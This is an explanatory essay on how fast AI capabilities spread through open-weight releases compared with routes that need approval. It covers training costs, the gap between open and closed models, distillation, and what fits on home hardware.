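# Why AI that runs on existing infrastructure spreads faster than AI that needs permission, and where oversight can still bind

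## What does it mean for an AI capability to use existing infrastructure?

Economists use the word "diffusion" for the spread of a technology from the few people who have it first to everyone else. AI diffuses by several routes at once, some much slower than others. A person with a gaming computer can download a capable AI model this evening and use it without telling anyone. A hospital that wants software to read its scans usually has to wait for a regulator to clear the product. A company that wants to run driverless taxis needs both permits and a fleet of cars.

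### Weights, training and inference

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are programs made up of many simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, stored as a number called a weight. During training, the network processes a vast collection of text, images or other examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, the first stage of training takes weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model.

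Inference means running a trained model, by giving it a question or a task and getting an answer. It takes far less computing than training. Training a leading model requires a data centre, a building full of networked computers, while a small enough model can run on one home computer. A capability can therefore be very expensive to create but almost free to copy.

Whether anyone can copy a model depends on what its developer does with the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so users can reach the model only through the developer's service or a partner's. The developer can refuse requests, repair a fault for every user at once, or end the service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Releasing weights cannot be undone. Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, can take a page down, and Bengio and colleagues think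 this puts off many casual bad actors, but it has no effect on copies people have already downloaded. Users can also retrain an open-weight model until it stops refusing harmful requests, which is much harder to do with a closed one. People without suitable hardware can still use open-weight models through a third-party host, a company that runs them on its own servers and sells access.

Frontier models are the most capable models at any given date, whether open or closed. So far closed models have usually led, though by a modest margin. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the average lag of open models at four months.

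An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a file system or a search engine, that let it take actions as well as write text. A browser agent operates websites through an ordinary web browser on a user's behalf. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Manus, an agent that can search the web, write software and make purchases online.

### Permission and plant

The phrase "existing infrastructure" tends to conflate two questions. One is whether an outside body, such as a regulator, a procurement office or a planning authority, has to approve the capability before it reaches its users. The other is whether somebody has to build or install large new equipment first. A capability may need approval, new equipment, both or neither.

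| Prior approval? | New plant? | Cases | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | An open-weight model on a home graphics card; a browser agent or a consumer chatbot, from the user's side | Someone downloads a file or opens an account |
| No | Yes | A consumer chatbot, from the provider's side | The provider builds or rents data-centre capacity |
| Yes | No | A cleared medical device, where the device is software on machines the hospital already owns; a government contract for an AI service | A regulator clears the product, or a procurement office signs |
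| Yes | Yes | A driverless taxi service; a new data centre | Authorities issue permits, and the operator buys the cars or puts up the building |

An AI capability has an open route if it can spread using equipment and networks already in place, without anyone's prior approval. Only the first row is open. A route is gated if it first needs a licence, a procurement decision or the building of new plant, so a "yes" in either column makes it gated.

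Among open-weight models, the clearest case is one that runs on a home graphics card. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, which has about 30 billion weights. At the usual 16 bits per weight, it would take up roughly 60 gigabytes, more than a gaming card can hold. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* page offers a 16.8-gigabyte version that stores most weights in about 4 bits each and fits on a card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Meta reports that this compression lowers accuracy by an average of 1.0% across 15 benchmarks, and that the model needs no cloud service or network connection once it is on the machine. Epoch AI, a research group, priced a top gaming card (the Nvidia RTX 5090) at under $2,500 in August 2025, and estimated that one such card could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier.

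Muse Glimmer comes with a copyright licence, Apache 2.0, that gives everyone permission in advance to use, change and sell the software, so nobody has to wait for approval. A taxi operator's licence, by contrast, requires a decision about each applicant, who may be refused. Meta's download page strongly recommends that people who deploy Muse Glimmer add their own safeguards, but Meta does not require them to.

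A consumer chatbot belongs in two rows of the table. Its users need only a phone and an account, but its provider needs data centres. Bengio and colleagues cite pledges of $500 billion over four years for one OpenAI building programme, Stargate. In the United States no regulator has to approve a chatbot before launch, but the data centres need permits and electricity, so the provider's growth depends on projects from the bottom row. The provider can also withdraw the service and leave users with nothing that works, whereas someone with Muse Glimmer on a home computer can keep using it. Most browser agents are in the chatbot's position, since the browser belongs to the user but the model usually runs on a company's servers. Most other AI use also runs on company servers for now. According to the trade publication Verdict, Meta acknowledged at the launch of Muse Glimmer that most deployments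 of large models still depend on the cloud.

The two kinds of approval in the third row differ in how much they block. When a regulator has to clear a medical product, nobody may sell it for that purpose until the regulator agrees. A procurement decision controls only one route to a product, so an agency may spend a year choosing an AI supplier while its staff use chatbots on their phones at home.

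"Open" and "gated" therefore describe routes by which a capability reaches users, and one capability may have several. Anybody can download Muse Glimmer and ask it about a rash. In many countries, a firm that wanted to sell hospitals a diagnostic product built on the same weights would have to get the product cleared first. A regulator that delayed that clearance would not stop anybody from asking the downloaded model about a rash.

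Whether an AI capability uses existing infrastructure also depends on who is using it. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), a study of AI use in 147 countries and regions, reports that 27% of people in low-income countries have reliable internet access. For the rest, a chatbot requires new network infrastructure.

### Availability, adoption and depth

The "spread" of an AI capability can mean its availability (whether people can get it), its adoption (how many of them use it), or its depth (how much consequential work it does for them). An open route directly affects availability, since most people with internet access can get a released file within hours. Its effect on adoption and depth is less certain.

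DeepSeek's R1 shows how much a model's availability and its depth of use can differ. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released R1's weights in January 2025, and the model performed about as well as OpenAI's closed o1 on a number of benchmarks. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article for the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, write that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". This is an opinion rather than a measurement, and taken literally it is surely false of a model that anyone could download. But their comparison with two later open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, is useful. They think these models can do many of the coding and agent tasks that businesses pay closed-model companies for. R1 was just as easy to get, so if they are right, the difference in depth of use came from how good the models were and had little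 to do with how people got them.

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on the gap between adoption and depth of use. It studied records of ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI sells to organisations, and measured use in output tokens, the word fragments a model generates. Total output grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had already adopted the product by June 2025, it grew about fourfold. A count of adopters would show no change among those firms, although they accounted for about half of the total growth. Tokens are an imperfect measure of depth, since a firm could quadruple its output by summarising more meetings, and OpenAI provided both the data and the researchers' pay. Still, the study is evidence against treating the date an organisation gets access to AI as the date AI starts to matter there.

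The same ambiguity lies behind a disagreement about how fast AI is spreading. Bengio and colleagues state that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, though very unevenly: over half the population uses it in some countries, but probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already objected to such comparisons in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that adoption is about use, and that a count of users leaves out how many hours each person spends with the technology. It also ignores that a personal computer was expensive, while trying a chatbot costs almost nothing. They expect AI's large economic effects to take decades, because people and firms change their habits slowly even when software arrives quickly.

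The point about hours is a fair criticism of the headline comparison, but the point about cost describes the advantage that existing infrastructure is supposed to provide. A chatbot is cheap to try because its users bought the phone and the network connection years ago for other reasons.

### An early version of the governance problem

The open route makes AI harder to oversee because many oversight tools assume large, visible facilities. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge master's dissertation, explains this difficulty by contrasting two pictures of the technology.

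In the first, which Kembery calls "Big Compute", a model's capability depends on how much computation goes into it. This helps regulators in three ways. Few companies can afford the data centres, so there are few to watch. The amount of computation roughly predicts how dangerous a model might be, so a law can attach duties to any model above a threshold before its release. The European Union's AI Act has such a threshold, as did the US executive order on AI in force when Kembery was writing. Chips and buildings are also physical, so inspectors can find and count them.

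In Kembery's second picture, "Proliferation", models are small, hidden from the authorities, easy for users to enhance, produced by many scattered computers, or open-weight. Each of these removes something the first picture relied on. A small model may be dangerous and still fall below the threshold, and a model on a home computer has no data centre to inspect. Kembery did not expect the second picture to replace the first, and warned that progress in small models might hit unknown limits.

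Muse Glimmer runs on a gaming card, but its development depended on Big Compute. Meta produced it by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, in this case Meta's own Muse Spark. Muse Glimmer does not count as frontier AI under Meta's safety framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark.

Kembery's contrast is about models and the computing behind them, so it sheds little light on medical devices, taxis or government contracts. The broader claim to test here is that AI spreads faster on open routes than on gated ones, and that it does so because there is no one to ask for permission. AI could spread faster on open routes for some other reason. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, noted that 40% of US employees reported using AI at work, up from 20% in 2023. Anthropic's explanations included AI's "deployability on existing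 digital infrastructure", along with the fact that it is useful for many things and easy to use without training. It added that rapid improvement probably strengthens all of these. It did not list the lack of a permission requirement among its explanations.

Comparing the four rows of the table can help separate delays caused by approval from delays caused by construction. Medical software that runs on a hospital's existing computers needs approval but no new infrastructure, so construction can't explain a delay. A chatbot provider short of data centres is held up by construction instead. The comparison is rough because the rows differ in other ways too. Software that reads scans does riskier work than a chatbot that drafts emails, and a careful hospital might take years to trust it even if no regulator existed.

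## Why would a capability that needs no permission spread faster?

### One supplier or every approval

A capability that needs no permission becomes available as soon as any one developer publishes it, but one that needs permission has to wait until everyone with a veto agrees. That can take a long time even if no approver is slower than any developer.

The numbers in this example are invented. Four developers are each building an open-weight model that can read medical scans, and each needs 12 months on average. A company wants to sell hospitals a product that does the same thing, and it needs approval from a regulator, a purchasing office, a hospital security team and an insurer. Each approval also takes 12 months on average. The waiting times are independent, so a delay in one doesn't affect the others. They are also exponentially distributed, so the chance of a wait ending in the next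 month is the same however long it has already lasted.

With four developers at work, the chance that one of them finishes on a given day is four times as high as with one, so the first model arrives after 12 ÷ 4 = 3 months on average. But the company has to wait for its slowest approver. If it applies to all four at once, the first approval arrives after 3 months on average, the next 4 months later (12 ÷ 3), the next after another 6 months and the last after another 12, for a total of 25 months. If each approver starts only when the previous one has finished, the average total is 4 × 12 = 48 months.

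After one year, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the four models has been released. The company has a 16% chance of holding all its approvals if it sought them at once, and a 2% chance if it sought them in sequence. The gap widens with more participants. With ten developers, the first model takes 1.2 months on average, while ten approvals sought at once take 35 months.

If one of the four developers gives up, the average wait for a model rises from 3 months to 4, but if one of the four approvers says no, the company can't sell the product at all.

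The weakest assumption here is that the four delays are independent. The table shows the average wait, in months, when they tend to be long or short together.

| How the four delays are related | First of four suppliers | Four approvals sought at once | Four approvals in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 | 25 | 48 |
| Half of each delay is the same length for all four | 7.5 | 18.5 | 48 |
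| All four delays are always equal | 12 | 12 | 48 |

If the delays are always equal, having four suppliers is no faster than having one, and the open route is no faster than seeking all the approvals at once. Approvals sought one after another still take 48 months on average, because average durations add up whether or not they are correlated.

Real delays probably fall between the top and bottom rows. Several open-weight developers might be waiting for the same chips, or for the same closed model to learn from. But some of these dependencies are weakening. Fortune (2026) reports that Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on Chinese-made processors. If so, a US restriction on chip exports would delay Meituan less than a competitor that relies on American chips. However, a Chinese government decision to restrict releases could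 delay every Chinese developer at once. Approvals can be correlated too, since good safety evidence may help persuade the regulator, the hospital and the insurer.

### Falling cost and the number of suppliers

The number of possible suppliers of a given capability tends to grow because the capability gets cheaper to reproduce. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) set out a simple model of this process in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

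Their model turns money into performance in two steps. Hardware (f_h) converts an investment *i* into computing operations, and algorithms (f_a) convert those operations into performance *p*, such as accuracy on a test, so p = f_a(f_h(i)). Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar could buy on AI chips doubled about every two years. About every nine months between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the computation needed to classify images with 93% accuracy. Together, these rates imply that the cost of a given result falls about 3.6-fold a year, or 160-fold in four years. This roughly matches the actual fall in the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

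Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this trend. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less investment over time, so more people and organisations can afford it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys better performance over time, so the largest spenders reach new capabilities first.

Suppose the cost of training a model with any given capability falls tenfold a year, and a leading company spends $100 million to reach some capability first. A firm with $10 million can match it after one year, a research group with $1 million after two, and a hobbyist with $10,000 after four. By then, a leader that still spends $100 million can train a model that would have cost $1 trillion at the start. The original capability has spread to hobbyists, but the leader can still outspend them by the same ratio.

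The leaders have also spent more each year, which increases their lead. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates of $4.6 million for training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. The lead shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra spending barely improves accuracy and smaller developers catch up.

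The basic model assumes that everyone has equal access to better algorithms and that people can use only the models they train themselves. Both assumptions are false. Leading developers now publish much less about their methods, which slows their followers. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training data in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023. When a developer releases its weights, everyone else can move faster because they can skip the cost of training.

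Falling costs also make it harder for developers to agree to hold a capability back. Pilz and colleagues think a coordinated pause would probably work only while few developers have the capability. This is the approval problem in reverse, because every developer has to cooperate for a pause to work. If each of four developers independently had an 80% chance of holding back for a year, the chance that all four would is 41%. With ten developers, it would be 11%.

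### How fast the cost is falling

The price of running a model is easier to observe than the cost of training one. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated what it cost to run each model through a benchmark, a standard test, at the cheapest price available at the time. They estimated that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The central estimate was about 5 for difficult science questions and about 12 for competition mathematics. It was also about 5 for software engineering, but they had so few models that the data are consistent with no fall at all.

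These figures are for models at the price-performance frontier, which no earlier model beat on both score and price. Across all models, prices fell at closer to half that rate. Gundlach and colleagues also analyzed open-weight models separately, because many companies can host the same model and competition keeps their profit margins low. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found that prices still fell about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

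Earlier estimates were higher. In 2025, Epoch AI compared prices per token and found that the price of a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. But newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they can cost more per task even when each token costs less. Gundlach and colleagues also count the tokens used, which makes their lower figure a better guide to what users pay. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price was falling by a factor of 13 a year.

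But the best available model has not been getting cheaper to use. Over the period Gundlach and colleagues studied, the cost of running the model with the record score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the record holders were larger and reasoned for longer. So some people may be unable to afford a new capability at first, even though they need nobody's permission to use it. Their wait might be short. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026), a task that costs $50,000 when an AI system first manages it would cost $500 two years later if costs fell tenfold a year. Epoch AI also warns that the fall in costs may slow, because very small models may never have strong general abilities, and because models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

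Researchers disagree much more about how quickly the computation needed for training is falling. The standard estimate, for 2012 to 2023, is that the computation needed to reach a given capability fell about threefold a year. It covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) argues that followers now catch up much faster. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI.) The analysis tracks the smallest amount of computation anyone had used to reach each of a series of capability levels. Between 2023 and 2025 that amount fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the levels.

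The method is sensitive to a few unusual models. If the first model to reach some level was trained wastefully, the next one will look like a huge advance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used much the same method to check its main results. It found annual reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10, and treated the approach as unreliable. Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed the literature in 2026 and found estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

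How long a small developer has to wait depends heavily on the figure used. In the simple model above, a developer with one hundredth of the leader's budget reaches the same capability about four years later if costs fall threefold a year, two years later if they fall tenfold, and just over one year later if they fall sixtyfold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3 to 60. It adds that if the trend continued until a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments could no longer control AI by overseeing large computing facilities.

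Some evidence also suggests that small developers gain less than these averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared models of different designs trained at several scales. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, needed about 6 times less computation than an older design in small training runs, and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that algorithms improve only about half as fast for someone whose computing budget stays fixed at a small scale. The 2025 experiments were tiny compared with real training runs, so extrapolating from them is risky. They also leave out better training data, which Ho thinks accounts for much of the progress. Still, they are a reason to doubt that hobbyists will soon train today's leading models from scratch. Downloading a model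 that somebody else has trained is far easier.

### Copies cannot be recalled

Copying a published model is nearly free, and the compressed version of Muse Glimmer takes about 22 minutes to download over a 100-megabit connection. Capabilities that need permission usually have costs that recur as they spread. A taxi operator needs more cars and another permit for each new city, and a medical software company may have to negotiate with each new hospital.

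Copying is also irreversible, whereas a regulator can suspend a product's clearance, a city can revoke a taxi permit, and an agency can cancel a contract. A gated product stays on the market only while every approval stands, but a published model stays available as long as anyone with a copy is willing to share it. If each of four approvers had a 5% chance of withdrawing its approval each year, the chance that all four approvals were still in place after five years would be only 36%. If a thousand people had a model on their computers and each had an even chance of deleting it, the chance that no copy survived would be effectively zero.

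This makes mistakes harder to correct on the open route, so Pilz and colleagues recommend that developers of advanced models give the weights only to responsible researchers. That would slow the spread but not stop it. Heim and Pilz point out in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that falling costs eventually let others train models with the same dangerous capabilities, even if the leading developers never release theirs.

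A published model can't be recalled, but the file does not improve by itself, and it is useless without hardware that can run it. Fortune reports that LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion weights. Even at 4 bits per weight, a model of that size would take up about 800 gigabytes, more than 30 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each can hold. Most people could use it only through a third-party host, which can end its service. Publication is therefore hardest to reverse in practice when the model is small enough to run at home.

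### The adoption curve

People do not all start using a capability on the day it becomes available. Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a levelling off as the remaining non-users become scarce. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here A(t) is the share of people using the technology at time t, K is the ceiling that adoption approaches, r is the steepness of the curve, and m is the date at which adoption reaches half of K. A delay before launch shifts the whole curve, including m, later by the length of the delay.

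While adoption is far below its ceiling, it grows by a nearly constant percentage each year, like compound interest. If r is 1 per year, the number of users multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so a product has about 2.7 times as many users at any date in this early period as one launched a year later. A higher r also compounds, but only from launch, and its benefit is small at first.

For the product that needed 25 months to collect four approvals, suppose that 1% of eventual users adopt it at launch and that r is 1 per year. The table compares cutting the wait by a year with making the curve 50% steeper. It gives the share of eventual users who have adopted the product, counting years from when the company applied for approval.

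| | After 3 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 25-month wait, r = 1 | 2.5% | 58% |
| 25-month wait, r = 1.5 | 3.8% | 94% |
| 13-month wait, r = 1 | 6.4% | 79% |

After three years, the shorter wait has raised adoption much more than the steeper curve has. The steeper curve overtakes it after about four years and is well ahead by the seventh. So if permission mainly delays the launch, its effect should be largest in the first few years and then fade as both products approach their ceilings.

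The formula treats the wait, the steepness and the ceiling as separate, but approval may affect all three. Doctors might take up a cleared product quickly because a regulator has checked it, and some hospitals would never use an uncleared one. In those cases, approval delays adoption but then makes the adoption curve steeper or raises its ceiling. Publication also doesn't guarantee heavy use, as the case of DeepSeek's R1 suggests.

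## How soon can a frontier capability be downloaded, and when does it run at home?

The wait to download a frontier capability is mostly the wait for somebody to publish an open-weight model that has it. Estimates of that wait range from about two months to about ten. The capability usually takes longer to reach home computers, because the strongest open-weight models are far too large to run on them.

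### How to measure a lag

The delay is usually measured from when a closed model first reaches a benchmark score to when an open-weight model reaches the same score. OpenAI's o1-preview, its first model that reasoned at length before answering, reached several such scores when it came out on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 reached several of the same scores when it came out on January 20, 2025. The delay for each of those scores was 130 days, or about 4.3 months.

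One benchmark can supply many clocks, say one for every five percentage points, and researchers average the results. They can date each finished clock by the open release or by the closed one. Dating by the open release gives a backward-looking gap, which shows how old the closed models are that today's best open model can match. Dating by the closed release gives a forward-looking gap, which shows how long a new closed capability will stay closed. People preparing for a capability want the forward-looking figure, but it can't be measured yet for the newest models because no open model has matched them.

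Leaving out capabilities that open models have not yet matched would make the forward-looking gap look too short. Suppose open developers need 4 months to match half of all new capabilities and 12 months to match the other half, for an average of 8. Six months after a group of capabilities appears, open models will have matched only the first half, and the average gap for those will be 4 months. Backward-looking gaps avoid this bias, and most of the estimates below use them. But they describe capabilities that open models have already matched, which may have been easier to copy than the newest ones.

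The lag also depends on how much of the closed model's performance the open model has to match. On Cloutier and colleagues' composite of benchmarks, R1 started 12 points behind the leading closed model. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview came out. Measuring to the updated R1 instead of the original therefore raises the lag from 4.3 months to 8.5.

The lag between open models and the frontier grows each day until a better open model appears. According to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By December 3 Kimi was still the best open-weight model, and the lag was 93 days. Customers who didn't need the weights had a shorter wait. According to Willison (2026), in *Introducing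 Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot began selling access to the model on October 23, 52 days after Fable 5.1.

### What the estimates show

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and uses it to compare the best open and closed models. Epoch has a similar index for hacking skills. A 2026 analysis looked at 17 benchmarks separately, of which nine were public and eight were private ones whose questions developers are not supposed to see. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the results of hacking tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Raschka used an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

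| Date | Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI scores, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI scores, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| 2026 | Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| 2026 | Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
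| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo, the best US open-weight model |

The estimates differ partly because they use different counting rules. In its May estimate, Epoch AI treated an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of statistical resamples. Requiring the open model to have the higher score would have raised the estimate from four months to six. Epoch AI also started counting from a later date than Raschka did. Suppose closed model A comes out in January, a clearly better model B in March, and an open model matches A in June. Raschka would get five months by counting from January, when A first reached the score, while Epoch AI would get three by counting from March, when A stopped being the best.

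The choice of test matters more. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the lag was almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones, probably because developers of open models train on tasks that resemble the public tests or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. Epoch AI gives much the same reason for thinking its own figure may be too low. The private figure may be somewhat too high, though probably not by enough to close the gap. People who run private tests often use third-party hosts to keep the questions secret, and a host with a faulty setup can make an open model look worse than it is. OpenAI has also had access to part of one private mathematics benchmark, which could have helped its closed models.

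AISI's tests suggest that the lag also varies with the length of the task. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking a piece of cryptography, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated corporate network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

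The open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost roughly $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was a weaker attacker and did worse on that network than a model seven months older. It roughly matched the closed model Opus 4.5, however, and on the short tasks that both always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50. One attempt with Opus therefore cost as much as dozens with V4-Pro.

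Open models can be only a few months behind closed ones and still be much less capable if the frontier has just jumped. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking skills of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps since it began testing, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warns that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag doesn't predict how soon open models will match those two. On the ECI, the average gap in the first five months of 2026 was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

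Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that it fell from almost 10 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. The 17-benchmark analysis found that the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. These starting points are only a month apart, so the trend depends a lot on which DeepSeek release is used. Cloutier and colleagues think the gap moves in cycles and that open models catch up in half the time of the previous cycle, but they have data on only three cycles.

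Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) shows the danger of extending a trend line. In June, it fitted a line to one Artificial Analysis index and forecast that the gap between open and closed models would reach zero around December 3. Raschka's figure for that day, from another Artificial Analysis index, is 93 days. The gap did close in the summer of 2024, when Epoch AI rated Meta's Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model, but OpenAI's first reasoning models reopened it.

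People sometimes confuse the gap between open and closed models with the gap between China and the United States, because most of the leading open-weight models are now Chinese. Epoch AI found that Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

For demanding work, I would put more weight on the private benchmarks than on the public indexes.

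People who use both open and closed models report longer lags than the indexes show. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) put the gap at about six months and expected it to stay between six and nine. Lambert builds and advocates for open models, so bias against them is unlikely to explain the estimate. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) reports that theoretical physicists use a rule of thumb of six months to a year and find open models less useful in practice. Cloutier and colleagues gave Kimi K3 a higher composite score than Claude Fable 5 but still prefer Fable for their daily work.

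The public indexes are more useful to anyone preparing for the earliest plausible date, as a lower bound on the lag. All of these measures also start from a closed model's public release, and developers often have the model for months before that. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model.

### How followers catch up

In the cycles that Cloutier and colleagues describe, one developer finds a new way to improve models and jumps ahead, as OpenAI did with o1. Other developers then work out the method and close the gap with far less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

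Followers can invent better methods, but the leaders have more computing power for experiments and can pay researchers more. Followers can also copy the leaders. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But even a developer that fully understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leaders would make further progress in that time. Leaders can copy followers too, and more easily when the followers publish their weights.

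Distillation, which Meta used to make Muse Glimmer, helps followers more, because the leader has already paid for the model that produces the training data. It also takes little data. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling Claude, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from it.

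How much of the original model's ability the new model keeps depends on the skill and on the new model's size. DeepSeek used R1 to train several sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. R1 scored 97.3% on a mathematics benchmark and 71.5% on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. The version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights scored 94.3% and 62.1%. The version with 7 billion kept most of the mathematics score, at 92.8%, but scored only 49.1% on GPQA. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but less than tenfold, across a broad range of skills.

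*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, a June 2026 blog post, gives distillation even less credit, arguing that it gives a model a helpful start in learning to reason but is far from the main reason for Chinese progress.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argues that Chinese developers would not slow down much if they lost access to American models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the effect of the distillation that Anthropic alleged very mixed. Lambert adds that developers now train more by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own trial and error and a teacher model's answers help less. If these writers are right, a closed developer that blocked distillation would lengthen the lag but not make it permanent.

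A closed developer could also keep its best model private, which would stop rivals from distilling it and leave them less to imitate. Open releases depend on developers choosing to publish their models. Epoch AI points out that Alibaba has leaned towards closed releases, Meta has changed its position more than once, and Baidu opened its models after seeing R1's success. A few such decisions could change the lag by months, whatever the state of the technology.

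### What fits on a home computer

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Whether a model runs at home depends first on whether its weights fit in the computer's fast memory. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, the sum is simple:

- A model with 32 billion weights needs 32 billion × 0.5 bytes = 16 gigabytes, which fits on one graphics card with 32 gigabytes, such as the Nvidia RTX 5090.
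- Kimi K3 needs 2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes, which would fill 44 such cards.

The 44 cards would cost up to $110,000 at Epoch AI's 2025 price of up to $2,500 each, not including the computers to put them in. The download would take about 31 hours over a 100-megabit connection.

A model also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the conversation because the model stores information about every token so far. To calculate what a gaming card can hold, Epoch AI allowed about 7 gigabytes for a conversation of 8,000 tokens and 2 for other software. It assumed 0.54 bytes per weight, since compressed files are rarely exactly 4 bits throughout. On these assumptions, the largest model that fits on a 32-gigabyte card has about 40 billion weights. But Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would take about 16 gigabytes of working memory.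 The largest model that fits would then have about 25 billion weights, so the 32-billion model in the example would need further compression.

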